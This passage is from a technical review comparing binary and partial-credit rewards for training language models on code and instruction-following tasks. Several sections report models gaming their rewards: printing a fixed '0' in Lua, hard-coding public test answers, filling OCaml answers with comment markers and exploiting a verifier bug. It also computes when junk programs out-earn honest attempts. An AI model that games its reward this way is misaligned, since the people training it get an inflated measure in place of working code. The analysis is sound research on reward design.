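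The ablations remove or replace parts of the reward, and all of them use several attempts. The last column below is the average published score on five benchmarks minus the average for plain GRPO.

| Reward | Codeforces pass@1 | Average gain over binary GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, plain GRPO | 31.61 | – |
| Pass rate alone | 29.41 | −0.8 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.23 | +0.1 |
| Difficulty and density weights alone | 37.62 | +2.2 |
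| Whole-suite reward alone | 34.68 | +1.0 |
| Pass rate + whole-suite reward | 35.75 | +1.6 |
| Difficulty weights + whole-suite reward | 35.11 | +0.5 |
| Difficulty and density weights + whole-suite reward | 40.44 | +3.5 |

The whole-suite reward alone gives no partial credit, yet it beats plain GRPO by 3.07 points on Codeforces. As described, it differs from the baseline only in discounting extra attempts and not dividing by the spread. About a third of the 8.83-point gain therefore does not come from partial credit.

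When a whole-suite reward is already present, most of the further gain comes from the density correction. On Codeforces, adding the raw pass rate to the whole-suite reward gains 1.1 points, adding difficulty weights instead gains 0.4, and adding weights corrected for both difficulty and density gains 5.8.

### Squaring, grouping and choosing better tests

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the shape of the reward instead of the weights on the tests. It runs the tests in order, counts those that a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total and squares the result. Squaring makes each further test worth more than the one before. A program that first fails on the 51st of 100 tests earns 0.25, and one that fails only the last earns 0.98.

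Their training set had 4,500 contest problems and about 4,200 prompts that asked the model to revise its own earlier program. Sometimes the prompt showed a failed test, and sometimes it only asked the model to doubt its answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, in groups of eight, and compared three rewards:

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.65 | 55.21 |
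| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Share passed before first failure | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| The same share, squared | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Linear partial credit accounts for about two thirds of the gain over the binary reward, and squaring it adds about 2 points more. The two benchmarks have 167 and 175 problems, so 2 points is three or four problems on either one. Averaging over 16 evaluation runs reduces the noise from sampling answers, but it doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed.

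Squaring the reward does little to offset the number of easy tests. In the example with 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones, suppose the easy tests come first and a slip causes the first failure on the seventh test. Fixing the slip lets all the easy tests pass, which raises the linear reward by 0.60 and the squared one by 0.72. Passing the first hard test then adds 0.05 to the linear reward, a twelfth as much as the fix, and 0.09 to the squared one, about an eighth as much.

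The order of the tests matters more. If a hard test came first, every program that failed it would earn zero, however many easy tests it passed. Fu and colleagues say that the squared reward discourages a model from exploiting the early tests, but they don't describe sorting the tests by difficulty. Their results support partial credit in a setting where the model was barely learning from the binary reward, but provide less evidence about easy tests in particular.

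The difficulty levels in *MiMo* come closer to a density correction. Xiaomi's team tried two ways of rewarding them. In the strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier ones. In the soft scheme, each level has a fixed number of points, split equally among its tests. If the easy and hard levels in the example are each worth half the reward, an easy test is worth 1/36 under the soft scheme and a hard one 1/4. Fixing the slip then gains 0.17, less than passing one hard test. Under the strict scheme, fixing the slip gains 0.5, and passing only one of the two hard tests gains nothing.

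The soft scheme divides by the number of tests in a level, much as the density correction does, except that the levels have sharp boundaries. Xiaomi plots both schemes against a baseline without difficulty levels but gives no figures for the difference. The model's final scores reflect a whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the scheme contributed.

Zhang and colleagues, whose capped partial credit is described above, also added new tests. They had a language model write faulty programs for each problem and kept those that passed some but not all of the existing tests. A model then wrote new tests intended to break these programs. A checking program removed inputs that violated the problem's rules, and a reference solution supplied the correct outputs. In one example, 12 faulty programs were used to add 75 tests to the existing 177, and 248 of the 252 remained after the checks.

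In the last step, the researchers chose 40 of these tests. They grouped the tests by which faulty programs they caught, then drew from each group in turn. Tests that all catch the same mistakes end up in one group, so near-duplicates no longer fill the suite. This achieves part of what a density correction would, but before training starts, and it sorts tests by what they detect. The density formula uses only pass rates, so it would make two equally easy tests share credit even if they checked different things.

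In the LiveCodeBench scores given earlier, the new tests added 2.4 points under a binary reward, about four times as much as the additional gain of about half a point from capped partial credit.

### Why a controlled study found no gain

In the runs described earlier, Li and colleagues got no improvement from weighting tests by difficulty. The simplest explanation is that their weights did not correct for how many tests were easy. They labeled about a third of each problem's tests easy, a third medium and a third hard. If 18 of 20 tests are easy and differ only slightly in pass rate, about a third of the suite is still labeled hard, including about five of the easy tests.

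If the labels carry weights of 1, 2 and 3, a truly hard test in the example is worth 0.075 instead of 0.05, and fixing a slip gains about 0.28 instead of 0.30, so the incentive hardly changes. The labels also stay fixed during training, while Wang and colleagues recompute theirs from every group.

Difficulty weights without a density correction gained only 0.1 points on average in the *VeRPO* ablation, and Li and colleagues also found almost no effect. The repository experiments by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this, since only rewards that corrected for the number of easy tests clearly beat the binary reward.

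The missing whole-suite reward explains less. In the *VeRPO* ablation, adding that reward to difficulty weights raised the average gain from 0.1 to 0.5 points and left the Codeforces score slightly lower. Adding it to the raw pass rate helped more, by 2.4 points on average. It might therefore have fixed the plain pass-rate runs of Li and colleagues, but probably not the weighted ones.

Test quality can't account for everything either. Invalid tests plausibly explain why Zhang and colleagues gained most from partial credit on their noisiest set, but Wang and colleagues still gained on problems that had already been filtered and verified. Bad tests might even hurt their method. If a test has the wrong expected output, correct programs fail it and its pass rate is close to zero, so the formula treats it as one of the hardest tests in the suite. Any wrong program that happens to match the bad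 output would get a large reward.

The baseline is a stronger rival explanation. Partial credit has more to add when a group has no successes, which happens more often in smaller groups. At a 10% success rate, 19% of groups of 16 (the size Li and colleagues used) would have no successes, compared with 35% of groups of ten (Wang and colleagues) and 43% of groups of eight (Fu and colleagues).

The size of the gains roughly follows this pattern. With several attempts per problem, all attempts in a group received the same reward in 60% to 70% of groups in the *VeRPO* binary baseline, and partial credit cut this to below 25%. Partial credit helped most in the *RefineRL* runs, where the binary reward barely improved on the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that their model solved in 20% to 90% of trials. A group of eight attempts rarely fails entirely on such problems, and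 partial credit added about a point or less. With one attempt per problem, the setting closest to that of Li and colleagues, the whole *VeRPO* method gained 1.26 points.

The density correction and the weak baselines could both contribute to the reported gains, and these experiments cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require training with density-corrected weights on the models, tests and groups of 16 that Li and colleagues used, which none of these studies does. The *VeRPO* ablations can't separate them either, because all of them allow several attempts. None of the three papers that report numerical gains gives pass@16, the measure on which Li and colleagues found that models trained on the pass rate fell behind.

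## Credit for programs that merely run

Most of the rewards described so far give nothing to a program that passes no tests. A model learning an unfamiliar programming language may rarely write a program that passes any, so some designers also reward code that compiles or runs without crashing. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Agnostics* and got a worse model.

The method trains models on languages that are rare in public code, such as Lua, Julia and Fortran. It scores a program only by what it prints for each input, so the same problems and tests work for every language. The training set held 5,369 problems from Codeforces. The model wrote 32 programs per problem for GRPO to compare, and the standard reward was binary. In a side experiment that trained Qwen3-4B on Lua, a program that ran to the end without an error but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2, while passing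 every test still earned 1.

The researchers trained two models this way. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed every test on 105 Codeforces problems held out of training and 499 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Reward in training | Codeforces, held out | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| Binary plus 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| Binary plus 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6 | 20.2 |

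The loss on LiveCodeBench may just be variation between runs. Two further binary runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9 and 21.6, so the binary model in the table was a lucky run. The loss on Codeforces is about ten points, which is much harder to explain by chance. Those problems come from the same source as the training problems, and a bad habit that earns reward in training should carry over most easily to similar problems. Both models still learned some Lua, since the untrained model scored 11 on LiveCodeBench.

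In the outputs the researchers inspected, the models often introduced their answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed the fixed string "0". The verifier runs the code and ignores the text around it, so the label did not affect the reward. During training, the average reward from the 0.2 bonus rose faster than the reward from full passes. The researchers also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and models hard-coded the answers to those tests.

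### When a junk program pays

Call a program junk if it ignores the problem and always runs. It earns 0.2 every time. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p, crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs and prints a wrong answer. Its average reward is

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c)

If a correct program scores 1, a program that runs but is wrong scores 0.2, and a crash scores 0, then honest attempts average 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2c, where p is the fraction that succeed and c is the fraction that crash. A junk program that always runs scores 0.2, which is higher than this average when p < c/4. For example, if 40% of honest attempts crash, junk scores higher whenever fewer than 10% succeed. At a 5% success rate, honest attempts average 0.16.

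A junk program's only advantage over a real attempt is that it never crashes. A real attempt that runs but gives the wrong answer earns the same 0.2, so a model whose code always ran would gain nothing by writing junk. Crashes are most common, and successes rarest, when the model barely knows the programming language, which is also when a designer is most tempted to offer the bonus for running.

For a bonus of size b, junk earns more when p < c × b / (1 − b).

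| Bonus for running | Junk earns more when p is below | With 40% crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05c | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11c | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.25c | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.43c | 17% |
| 0.5 | c | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.5c | 60% |

In the last row, honest attempts can at best match the junk, because if 40% of them crash, at most 60% can succeed. The formula also implies that junk never scores higher on average on a problem the model solves at a rate above b, whatever the crash rate. With a bonus of 0.2, a model therefore has reason to keep trying on problems it solves at least a fifth of the time and to give up on many of the others. On a problem it never solves, junk scores higher on average if any honest attempts crash.

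Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues do not give crash rates for Lua, but their figures for OCaml allow a rough estimate. A language model that labelled bugs found syntax errors in 55% of the untrained model's OCaml programs, and in 35% after training with the binary reward. A program with a syntax error cannot run, so with a bonus of 0.2 for running, the success rate at which real attempts earn as much as junk programs was at least 14% before training and 9% after it. The trained model solved 7% of the LiveCodeBench problems in OCaml. The bonus would have given more reward to junk programs than to real attempts both before and after training.

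Shrinking the bonus lowers the break-even rate but, like the capped partial credit described earlier, does not help under GRPO when no program in the group fully passes. If 40% of such a group crash and the rest print wrong answers, the crashes get an advantage of −1.22 and the wrong answers get +0.82, whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.02. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, 72% of groups of 32 contain no success. The size of the bonus matters once a program passes. In a group with one full pass, 13 crashes and 18 wrong answers, a program that merely runs gets an advantage of +0.31 under a bonus of 0.2 and −0.13 under a bonus of 0.02.

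The team dropped the bonus and found it unnecessary. For Fortran, it added advice about the language to the training prompts. To write this advice, the researchers collected faulty programs from the untrained model and asked a stronger model what the untrained one had misunderstood. The untrained model passed every test on only 0.09% of attempts at the training problems, or 158 programs, but that was enough for the binary reward to work. Over the training run, 6.6% of attempts succeeded, and the finished model solved 15% of the LiveCodeBench problems without the advice, up from about zero.

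### Ladders for small models

Credit for running has a better case where a model solves almost nothing and no such advice is enough. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to write Python for contest problems. When they examined how code models failed on these problems, they found that about 60% of failures printed a wrong answer and about 25% printed nothing. A program that computes the right number and forgets to print it gets the same zero as a syntax error under a binary reward. Their reward has a step for each stage:

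- 0.2 if the program is valid Python
- 0.4 if it also runs without an error
- 0.6 if it also prints something
- 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed, once it passes any

They combined this with a security score from a tool that scans for risky code, but every program in the final evaluation passed the scan, so the security score made no difference there.

The best model trained this way wrote valid Python for 12 of the 20 evaluation prompts, compared with 9 for a model with only supervised training. It passed at least one test on one prompt (the "5%" in the paper), and the supervised model passed no tests. Models from two other reinforcement learning runs wrote valid Python for only 3 and 5 prompts. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and note that it doesn't compare the binary reward with partial credit.

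A one-line program that prints "0" would earn 0.6 on every problem under this reward. Since 40% of the best model's programs were not valid Python, its real attempts could average at most 0.6 even if all the valid ones were perfect. The published figures do not show whether the model wrote such one-line programs. The average rewards in the evaluation are 0.40 or 0.41, of which the security score alone contributes 0.40. Valid Python on 12 of 20 prompts should have added at least 0.07, so these averages seem to leave out the credit for the early steps.

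In a follow-up with 100 prompts, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a model first with the binary reward and then with partial credit. The model wrote valid Python for 63% of the prompts and passed at least one test on 9%. Training with the binary reward alone made the model worse than it was after supervised training, and using partial credit from the start produced valid Python for only 27% of the prompts.

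Ending training with a reward for valid Python should raise the share of valid Python, so the 63% is little evidence of problem solving. Passing one test is also little evidence, because a fixed string can match the expected answer to one input by chance. The 27% is more surprising, because a model that had learned to exploit this reward would at least write code that parses. Partial credit from the start therefore probably failed because training was unstable, not because the model was exploiting the reward.

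*Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* (2026), from the software company nilenso, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with graded credit for passing the type checker, compiling and passing tests. A binary reward had given the model almost no signal. After training with graded credit, its code compiled in about seven of ten attempts, up from two. It also solved more problems, mostly easy and medium ones, but much of the gain was in programs that now compiled but failed their tests.

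Several earlier runs had collapsed. In one, the model filled its answers with comment markers, and in another it answered in prose. In a third, it repeated empty code blocks because a bug in the verifier gave malformed blocks a steady partial score. Even when the rewards worked, the model often settled for a reliable middling score rather than risk attempting a correct solution, as the break-even calculation predicts. The author spent most of the project reading outputs and closing such loopholes.

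### Markers that another model inserts

Programs for machine learning competitions fail in more stages than contest programs do. An agent has to load the data, build and train a model, and write a file of predictions, and only the file gets a score. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 such tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts these competitions. Their reward works as follows:

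1. The agent writes a program.
2. A frozen copy of the original model adds print statements that report each stage: importing libraries, loading data, building the model, training it, and running it on the test data.
3. The program runs, and the verifier searches its printed output for these reports.
4. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each report found adds 0.1. If the program produces a valid submission, it gets the competition's own score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

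The researchers used a separate copy because an agent that wrote the print statements itself could collect the credit without doing the work. The protection looks incomplete, since an agent could still print the expected phrases from its own code, but it would gain very little. Reaching all five stages without a valid submission earns −9.5, and a valid submission with a score of 0.5 earns 10 points more. On a scale where complete failure is 0 and that submission is 1, the five stages together are worth about 0.05. A valid file of useless predictions earns only its own low score.

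Yang and colleagues show a comparison on three tasks, where stage credit made average scores rise faster and level off sooner. Runs that never produced a valid submission were more common without it. The team chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid submission in 128 tries, so the comparison doesn't cover tasks on which it produced none.

The same study describes a shortcut that arose without stage credit. One task asks for the phrase in a tweet that best supports a given sentiment. With only the final score as reward, the agent stopped training models and wrote a program that used the competition's scoring formula to search each test tweet for a phrase. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of loading the training data, a step that earned no reward by itself.

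*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a far more generous scheme. An agent gets 0.1 for the right format and 0.3 for a program that runs. The other 0.6 depends on how its predictions compare with those of human competitors: 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 each for reaching the bronze and silver levels, and 0.1 for gold. A program that runs and writes useless predictions in the right format would therefore earn 0.4, as much as an honest attempt that finishes below the median.

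### Ending the credit after a warm-up

Stage credit in the Kaggle tasks ends when a program produces a valid submission. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, Sun and colleagues instead ended partial credit at a fixed point in training. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The model writes the factory as a program, and each test sends in a robot that the factory must accept or reject. The main experiment used a family of puzzles in which the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern of colors.

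The model solved these puzzles only under the schedule that switched from the pass rate to the binary reward. All the runs used the same model, so the comparison isolates the effect of ending partial credit.

A factory that ignores the puzzle can also earn some of this credit. If it sends every robot straight to the exit, it passes every test whose tape it should accept. If half of the tests are like this, it earns 0.5, which could be part of why the pass rate alone stopped helping. Under the binary reward, the same factory earns nothing, and rare successes have a strong effect. Each training step sampled 768 programs, so a success rate of only 0.1% would yield about three correct programs every four steps, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of +3.87.

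The researchers saw the same long plateau and sudden jump with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. A 100-step warm-up also made training faster and steadier on a related family of puzzles that the model could occasionally solve at the start. But on a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate rose a little and then stopped rising, and full passes stayed at zero. Li and colleagues got no gain from the same two-stage schedule on ordinary contest problems.

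Sun and colleagues also replaced the warm-up with training on easier puzzles. Practice on puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model to master the main family, but practice on puzzles of about the same difficulty that treat the tape as a binary number did not.

### Easier problems instead of denser rewards

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared the two approaches on a task that has no tests to count. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each, and must write out the path from the center to a named endpoint. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never succeeded, so ordinary training with a binary reward had no successes to reinforce.

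They then tried VinePPO, a method that scores every step of the model's reasoning. It samples several continuations from just before a step and several from just after it, and measures how often each set ends in a correct answer:

credit for a step = success rate after the step − success rate before it

If no continuation ever succeeds, both rates are zero, so every step gets zero credit. The reward is dense in principle but then contains no more information than the binary one. Partial credit for tests can still provide information, because a program can pass one test even if no program passes them all.

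Another method, which rewards progress, draws the continuations from a separate model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two such models, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard networks. About half of the steps received non-zero credit with the first model, and about 60% with the second. The trained model still solved nothing, and its answers often turned into repeated characters. This failure is stronger evidence against dense rewards, because training went wrong even though the signal was present. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one being trained. A third method, meant to encourage varied answers, also failed.

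The researchers succeeded by making half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points, and keeping the binary reward. Two other kinds of easier problem failed. With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, and with five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Mixing all the difficulties in equal parts also taught the model to solve the hard networks, and the researchers did not have to find the right difficulty in advance.

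In an earlier blog post, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that supervised training on a stronger model's successful answers also helped. They left this method out of the comparison because it ties later training to the style of those answers.

Easy problems are less risky than a bonus for programs that run, because easy and hard networks are in different rollout groups, so success on one never makes an honest attempt at the other look worse. In the Lua experiment, the junk program and the honest attempt were in the same group. However, the evidence for easier problems comes mainly from only one artificial task and one small model, and the task has no equivalent of a partly correct program.

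### What a program that ignores the task can earn

The table compares the rewards in these experiments that gave credit short of a full solution.

| Training task | What earns credit | Credit for ignoring the task | When the credit ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | Running without an error | 0.2, always | Never | Junk programs and fewer full passes |
| Python, small model | Parsing, running, printing | 0.6, always | Never | More valid code, one prompt with a passed test |
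| OCaml | Type-checking, compiling, passing tests | Some, for any code that compiles | Never | Far more valid code, after several collapsed runs |
| Kaggle tasks | Reaching stages of the pipeline | At most about 0.05 of a typical valid score | At a valid submission | Faster learning |
| Factory puzzles | Share of tests passed | The share that a trivial factory passes | After the warm-up | Nearly 100% on one family, zero on a harder one |

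Only the factory experiment tested one of these differences by itself, namely whether the credit ended. The Kaggle study gives a reason for having another model insert the markers but did not train an agent that wrote its own markers. Who produces the evidence matters most when credit depends on text that the model controls. In the Lua case, the evidence was sound because the program really had run, but running did not show whether the program addressed the problem.

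A designer can measure this weakness before training by scoring a program that prints a constant, and correct for it by rewarding only results above that score. Shen and colleagues did something similar for terminal agents when they rejected tasks in which a test passes before the agent has acted. The correction leaves most of the credit in a pass rate but would remove the entire Lua bonus, because printing "0" earns the full 0.2.

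## Two instructions at once, one easy and one hard

In the Lua experiment, a model collected partial credit with programs that ignored the problem. Partial credit can also hinder a model's learning when it earns every point without gaming the scoring. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton University in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, using tasks that consisted of two instructions about the form of a response.

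The instructions come from IFBench, a benchmark introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). It has 58 constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. A program checks whether the response meets each one, so the results can't be due to a language-model judge's errors.

### A verb, then the alphabet

The researchers added the same two constraints to 4,000 ordinary prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on them with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint a response satisfied. The other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Each group had 96 responses, three times as many as in any run described so far.

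In the lopsided pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z. "Ask Bob calmly; don't exaggerate" satisfies both. Ordinary responses quite often start with a verb but almost never follow the alphabet. In the even pair, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line, and the model was about equally likely to satisfy either instruction at the start of training.

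With the lopsided pair, the learning curves separate. Under partial credit, the model learned to start with a verb and did not learn the alphabet rule. Under the binary reward, it learned both. With the even pair, the model learned both constraints under either reward. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other small models:

| Model | Lopsided pair | Even pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Start with a verb; each word starts with the next letter | Exactly 13 numbers; each word on a new line |
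| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | At least 5 pronouns; each sentence starts with the last word of the one before | Start with a verb; at least 5 pronouns |
| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | At least 5 pronouns; each sentence has exactly 5 more words than the one before | Quotes nested three levels deep; no word more than 10 times |

The binary reward's advantage on the lopsided pair is less reliable than the curves make it look. With that reward, Qwen learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the other half. Suppose satisfying both constraints is worth 1 to the user and satisfying only the easy one is worth v. A binary run is then worth about 0.5 on average and a partial-credit run about v, so partial credit is the better choice for a single run if v is above about one half. If a developer does three binary runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

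Luck matters because the model learns nothing from the binary reward until it happens to satisfy both constraints. One run samples about 1.5 million responses, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 96 an advantage of +9.75, so a few early successes may be enough to start the learning.

The experiment also doesn't show how common the stall is. The researchers tried several pairs with each model and published the ones whose behavior they considered representative.

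### Why common responses grow first

Shang and colleagues explain the stall with a simplified model of training. Each possible response y has a score, called a logit, and the model gives y with a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If training on one response leaves the logits of the others alone, then

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its reward, and V is the average reward over all responses. The second factor is the advantage, without GRPO's division by the spread. The first factor appears because training can reinforce a response only when the model produces it. A common response with a small advantage can therefore grow faster than a rare one with a large advantage.

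Suppose the model gives a half-right response 30% of the time, a fully right one 1% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. Partial credit scores these 0.5, 1 and 0, so the expected reward V is 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16. Under the binary reward, V is 0.01. The "push" in this table is each response's probability times its advantage.

| Response | Probability | Advantage, partial credit | Push, partial credit | Advantage, binary | Push, binary |
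|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-right | 0.30 | +0.34 | +0.102 | −0.01 | −0.003 |
| Fully right | 0.01 | +0.84 | +0.0084 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |
| Wrong | 0.69 | −0.16 | −0.110 | −0.01 | −0.007 |

Training with partial credit pushes the half-right response about 12 times as hard as the fully right one. Training with the binary reward pushes the half-right response slightly down, and only the fully right one gains.

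Under partial credit, the fully right response can become less likely even though it has the largest advantage in the table. Probabilities add up to 1, so a response becomes more likely only if its push is larger than the probability-weighted average push. If there are many different wrong responses and each is rare, nearly all of that average comes from the half-right response, and it is about 0.30 × 0.102 = 0.03. The fully right response has a push of 0.0084, so it becomes less likely.

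GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which further weakens the signal from a success under partial credit. A group of 96 with these proportions has one fully right response, 29 half-right ones and 66 wrong ones. The half-right responses widen the spread, so the fully right response gets an advantage of +3.43 under partial credit, against +9.75 under the binary reward. Each half-right response gets +1.38 under partial credit.

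### How long the delay can last

As the half-right response takes over, V approaches 0.5 and its advantage shrinks toward zero. Only the rare full successes can then move the model. If the model gives fully right responses with probability p and half-right ones otherwise, the equations reduce to

rate of change of p = p² × (1 − p)²

Training takes about 108 units of time to reach even odds from p = 0.01, and about 1,013 from p = 0.001. So each tenfold drop in p while the half-right response grows makes the recovery about ten times longer.

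The main result in the paper, Theorem 1, makes this precise. It compares two ways of training the same model:

1. The reward gives the best response the most, one mediocre response a middling amount, and every other response less than the model's starting average.
2. The reward is identical, except that the mediocre response gets the lowest reward instead of a middling one.

The theorem is about how long the average reward, measured on the first scale, takes to come within a small margin of the best possible. For any length of time T, this takes at least T longer with the first way of scoring than with the second if the best response is rare enough at the start. When the other responses earn 0, the second way is the binary reward.

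Training with the middling reward can take "arbitrarily longer", but both training times grow without limit as the best response becomes rarer, and the proven ratio between them grows slowly. If the best response starts with probability p, the researchers prove that training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the middling reward and at most on the order of 1/p without it. The ratio of these bounds grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/p, so making the best response a million times rarer raises it by a factor of about 2.9. The true slowdown could be larger, but the proof doesn't establish that.

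The detailed conditions are also strict. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the fully right response must start with a probability below about 8 in a million, and the wrong responses must start with a combined probability between 2.5% and 5%. The half-right response must then start at 95% or more, so the proof covers a model that already gives it nearly every time.

The stall also occurs in simulations under milder conditions. The researchers gave five possible responses rewards of 1 for the best, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The mediocre response started at a probability of 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. In each case, probability first concentrated on the mediocre response and stayed there for a while, longer when the best response started lower. When the mediocre response also earned −1, the best response's probability rose from the start. The pattern was similar when they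 estimated each update from sampled responses.

The proof makes simplifications that matter for language models. It covers a single prompt and a model with one linear layer of scores, and it assumes that training follows the exact average over all possible responses. The last assumption makes the binary reward look better than it is in practice. A response with a probability of one in a million contributes a little to every update in the exact average, but in a real run it contributes nothing until the model samples it. This is why the binary runs on the alphabet rule failed half the time.

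### Stalling without exploitation

In the three-part task described at the start, the reward favored giving up on the hard part. In the Princeton theory, the fully right response earns 1 and the half-right one earns 0.5, so the reward ranks them as the user would, but the model stalls before it learns to give the fully right response.

When junk earns more than honest work, further training reinforces the junk, so the designer has to change what earns credit. Medical checklists are an example, because a response can earn credit on easy criteria in place of the decisive one. If the model has instead stalled at satisfying only the easy instruction, it can improve without any change to how the scoring ranks responses, for instance by practising the hard one until it sometimes satisfies both.

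The two-constraint experiment may have some of both problems. A failed attempt at the alphabet rule could also be less likely to start with a verb. It would then earn less on average than an ordinary response, as in the three-part task.

*The Peril of Preference* (2025) describes one remedy for the stall, called CoRPO. It keeps the partial scores but compares them with a minimum quality level, instead of the group average, until the model reliably reaches that level. If the minimum is 0.75, a half-right response gets an advantage of −0.25 and a wrong one −0.75, so training discourages both, the wrong one more strongly. On a code verification task, CoRPO made training more stable and improved results on unfamiliar problems.

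For models that start with almost no full successes, Shang and colleagues also point to the warm-up schedule of Sun and colleagues.

### When partial credit teaches both

Partial credit worked well on some of the paper's lopsided pairs. With it, Qwen3-1.7B quickly learned both to use every standard punctuation mark and to mention at least seven names from a list. In another pair, it quickly learned both to start with a verb and to print the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. The binary reward succeeded on one of these pairs and failed on the other.

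The theory allows for this if training on one response also changes the probability of others. The extra term is the same kind of inner product as in the gradient probe of Li and colleagues. Reinforcing a half-right response helps the fully right one if the two are similar enough inside the model, and hurts it if training on them changes the model in opposite directions. The researchers prove that an opposing pair makes the stall longer. For a very similar pair, rewarding the half-right response may be necessary for the model to reach the best one.

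An extreme case shows why similarity matters. Suppose the model learns the two constraints as separate skills, satisfying the easy one with probability a and the hard one with probability b, independently. The average partial reward is (a + b)/2, so improving either probability by one percentage point adds half a point to the reward, regardless of the other probability. The average binary reward is a × b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.01, a one-point improvement on the hard constraint adds 0.6 points, while the same improvement on the easy one adds only 0.01. In this case, partial credit never stalls, but the binary reward gives the model little incentive to improve on the easy constraint.

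The published pairs fit this explanation. The alphabet rule, the chain of first and last words, and the growing sentences all caused a stall, and they all govern the whole text, so a model can't satisfy them by adding something to an ordinary response. But it can add a list of names, some punctuation marks or the multiples of 7 to almost any response, so reinforcing ordinary responses that start with a verb does no harm. This pattern comes from five pairs, and nobody has tested it directly.

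Similarity also helps explain the even pairs, which the simple arithmetic does not. If a model satisfies each of two constraints 10% of the time, independently, 18% of its responses are half-right and 1% are fully right. Together, the half-right responses get eight times as strong a push as the fully right ones, which alone would suggest a stall. But half of them satisfy one constraint and half the other, so training on them strengthens both skills that a full success needs.

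### Rubrics with many criteria

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared graded and binary rewards at Meta on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. Their benchmark has 1,645 prompts, each with an expert-written rubric of up to 20 criteria. Some prompts give six or more instructions at once, some depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, and some test whether the model obeys a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. The training prompts were separate, and a language model wrote their rubrics. Another model, which the team had trained on human judgments, checked each criterion.

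The team tried three rewards: all-or-nothing, the fraction of criteria satisfied, and an equal mix of the two. Under the mix, a response that meets six of seven criteria scores 0.43 and one that meets all seven scores 1. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the response met every criterion.

| Reward in training | Many instructions at once | Earlier conversation | System prompt | Average |
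|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that a stricter reward gives the model more reason to satisfy the whole rubric. The printed averages rise with strictness, but one of them is wrong. The three scores for the equal mix average 52.8, not 55.7, which repeats the score in the first column. With the corrected figure, the mix scores below the fraction reward, so the averages no longer rise with strictness. All-or-nothing scoring still leads its nearest rival by 4.5 points, but the table has no error bars.

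The row for the fraction reward also looks odd, because its model scores almost 15 points lower on many instructions at once than on earlier conversation, while every other model in the paper scores higher. The paper may have printed the two scores in the wrong order. The average would still be 53.6, but the individual scores are too doubtful to show that partial credit helps with long conversations.

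The team's second explanation is noise. The verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria, and the fraction reward may pass more of those mistakes on to the model. Suppose the verifier is wrong on 10% of its checks, independently, and a rubric has seven criteria. A complete response passes all seven checks 48% of the time, and a response that misses one criterion passes them all 5% of the time. Under the fraction reward, the same two responses earn 0.90 and 0.79 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 each. Relative to the noise, the two rewards separate these responses about equally well, which makes the explanation less convincing. The binary reward also gives a complete response a score of 0 more than half the time.

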